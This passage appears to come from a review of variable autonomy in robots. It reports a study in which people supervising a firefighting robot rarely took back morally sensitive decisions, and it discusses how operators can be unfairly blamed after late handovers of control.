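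The same researchers tested the arrangement with 72 people in Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman (2025), in *Agent Allocation of Moral Decisions in Human-Agent Teams*. Participants supervised a simulated firefighting robot in a simple computer game. They had to make decisions such as whether to send firefighters in to rescue a badly injured victim. The software rated each situation from 0 to 6 for moral sensitivity, using formulas based on a survey of 54 people. For a rescue when the temperature was above the safety threshold and the victim was far from the source of the fire, the formula was:

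moral sensitivity = 6.47 − 0.05 × minutes until the building may collapse

This gives a rating of 4.47 with 40 minutes left and 5.47 with 20 minutes left. Each participant worked with two versions of the robot. The less autonomous version handed the person every decision rated above 3.5, while the more autonomous version handed over only those rated above 5. The less autonomous version would therefore leave the rescue decision to the person in both cases, but the more autonomous version would make it alone with 40 minutes left.

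The survey suggested that people became uncomfortable with a machine making decisions rated above about 4.2. Participants should therefore have taken back the decisions rated between 4.2 and 5 that the more autonomous robot kept. On average they took back only 27% of them, although this varied greatly from person to person. Only 53% of participants noticed any difference between the two versions of the robot, even though one passed 71% of decisions to the person and the other passed 19%.

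Verhagen and colleagues scored meaningful control by measuring five things, including how well participants understood the situation and how responsible they felt, and taking the lowest of the five. The average score was 51% with the less autonomous robot and 47% with the more autonomous one, a small but statistically significant difference. People took back more decisions when the screen showed the possible consequences of each option, but this did not significantly change their overall control score.

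The 4.2 cut-off reflects how comfortable people felt, so the other 73% of those decisions were not necessarily mistakes. Participants were mostly young and highly educated, and no lives were at stake. The experiment also had no version in which the person made every decision, so it cannot show how much control variable autonomy adds or removes. Even so, the results seriously weaken the idea that being able to intervene is enough. The participants had a button, a clear display and only one robot to supervise, and they still left most of the doubtful decisions to it.

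Researchers have not settled on one way to measure this kind of control. Van den Bosch, Van Diggelen and colleagues (2025) divide it into subjective, normative and moral control, and tested their measures in an experiment on sorting patients during a pandemic. People who are given responsibility may not feel it. In *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions* (2025), participants reported less responsibility when they interacted with AI systems.

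### Blame after a late handover

A person can also be responsible for a failure without the power to prevent it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. An operator can similarly absorb the blame for an accident, which protects the technology and the company that made it.

TU Delft's *Ensuring that humans don't become a machine's moral crumple zone* (2023) describes the death of Jeremy Banner in Florida in 2019. Banner had switched on his Tesla's autopilot about ten seconds before a truck turned onto the road ahead, and the car drove under its trailer. Although the car did not hand control back to Banner, the crash shows how a manufacturer can describe a driver as responsible at all times when the driver may have had little realistic chance to react.

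Variable autonomy can make the problem worse because it formally transfers control. Suppose a robot's navigation software fails on a slope and the switcher passes control to the operator, who is talking to the team leader. An alarm sounds, and three seconds later the operator looks up, sees a tilted picture, and reaches for the joystick as the robot falls. A log of autonomy levels would show that the operator was in control for the last few seconds, so the accident would look like human error.

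In an interview with TU Delft, the roboticist David Abbink argues that a person's responsibility must be proportional to their ability and authority to control the system. By this standard, the operator on the slope is not to blame. But Abbink also describes simulation studies in which people held the driver of an automated car responsible even when they knew this was unreasonable. So even if a manual assigns responsibility fairly, colleagues, reporters or a jury may still blame the operator.

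Human-initiative control prevents unwanted handovers, but others can still blame an operator for failing to take over. Designers can do more by making sure a handover is possible before it happens. The software can check that the operator is watching, as the switcher by Panagopoulos and colleagues does, or the robot can stop and wait. If the robot cannot stop, as on the slope, the software should keep trying to protect it until the operator responds.

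To judge the operator fairly, investigators also need records of when the alarm sounded, what was on the screen, what else the operator had to do and how long they had to react. The experts in the 2024 discussion all wanted to know why an operator had missed a moral decision before judging how much control there had been. An operator who ignored a clear warning for ten minutes may well deserve blame, but if the warning came three seconds before the fall, investigators should look at the people who designed the handover and those who decided to use it.
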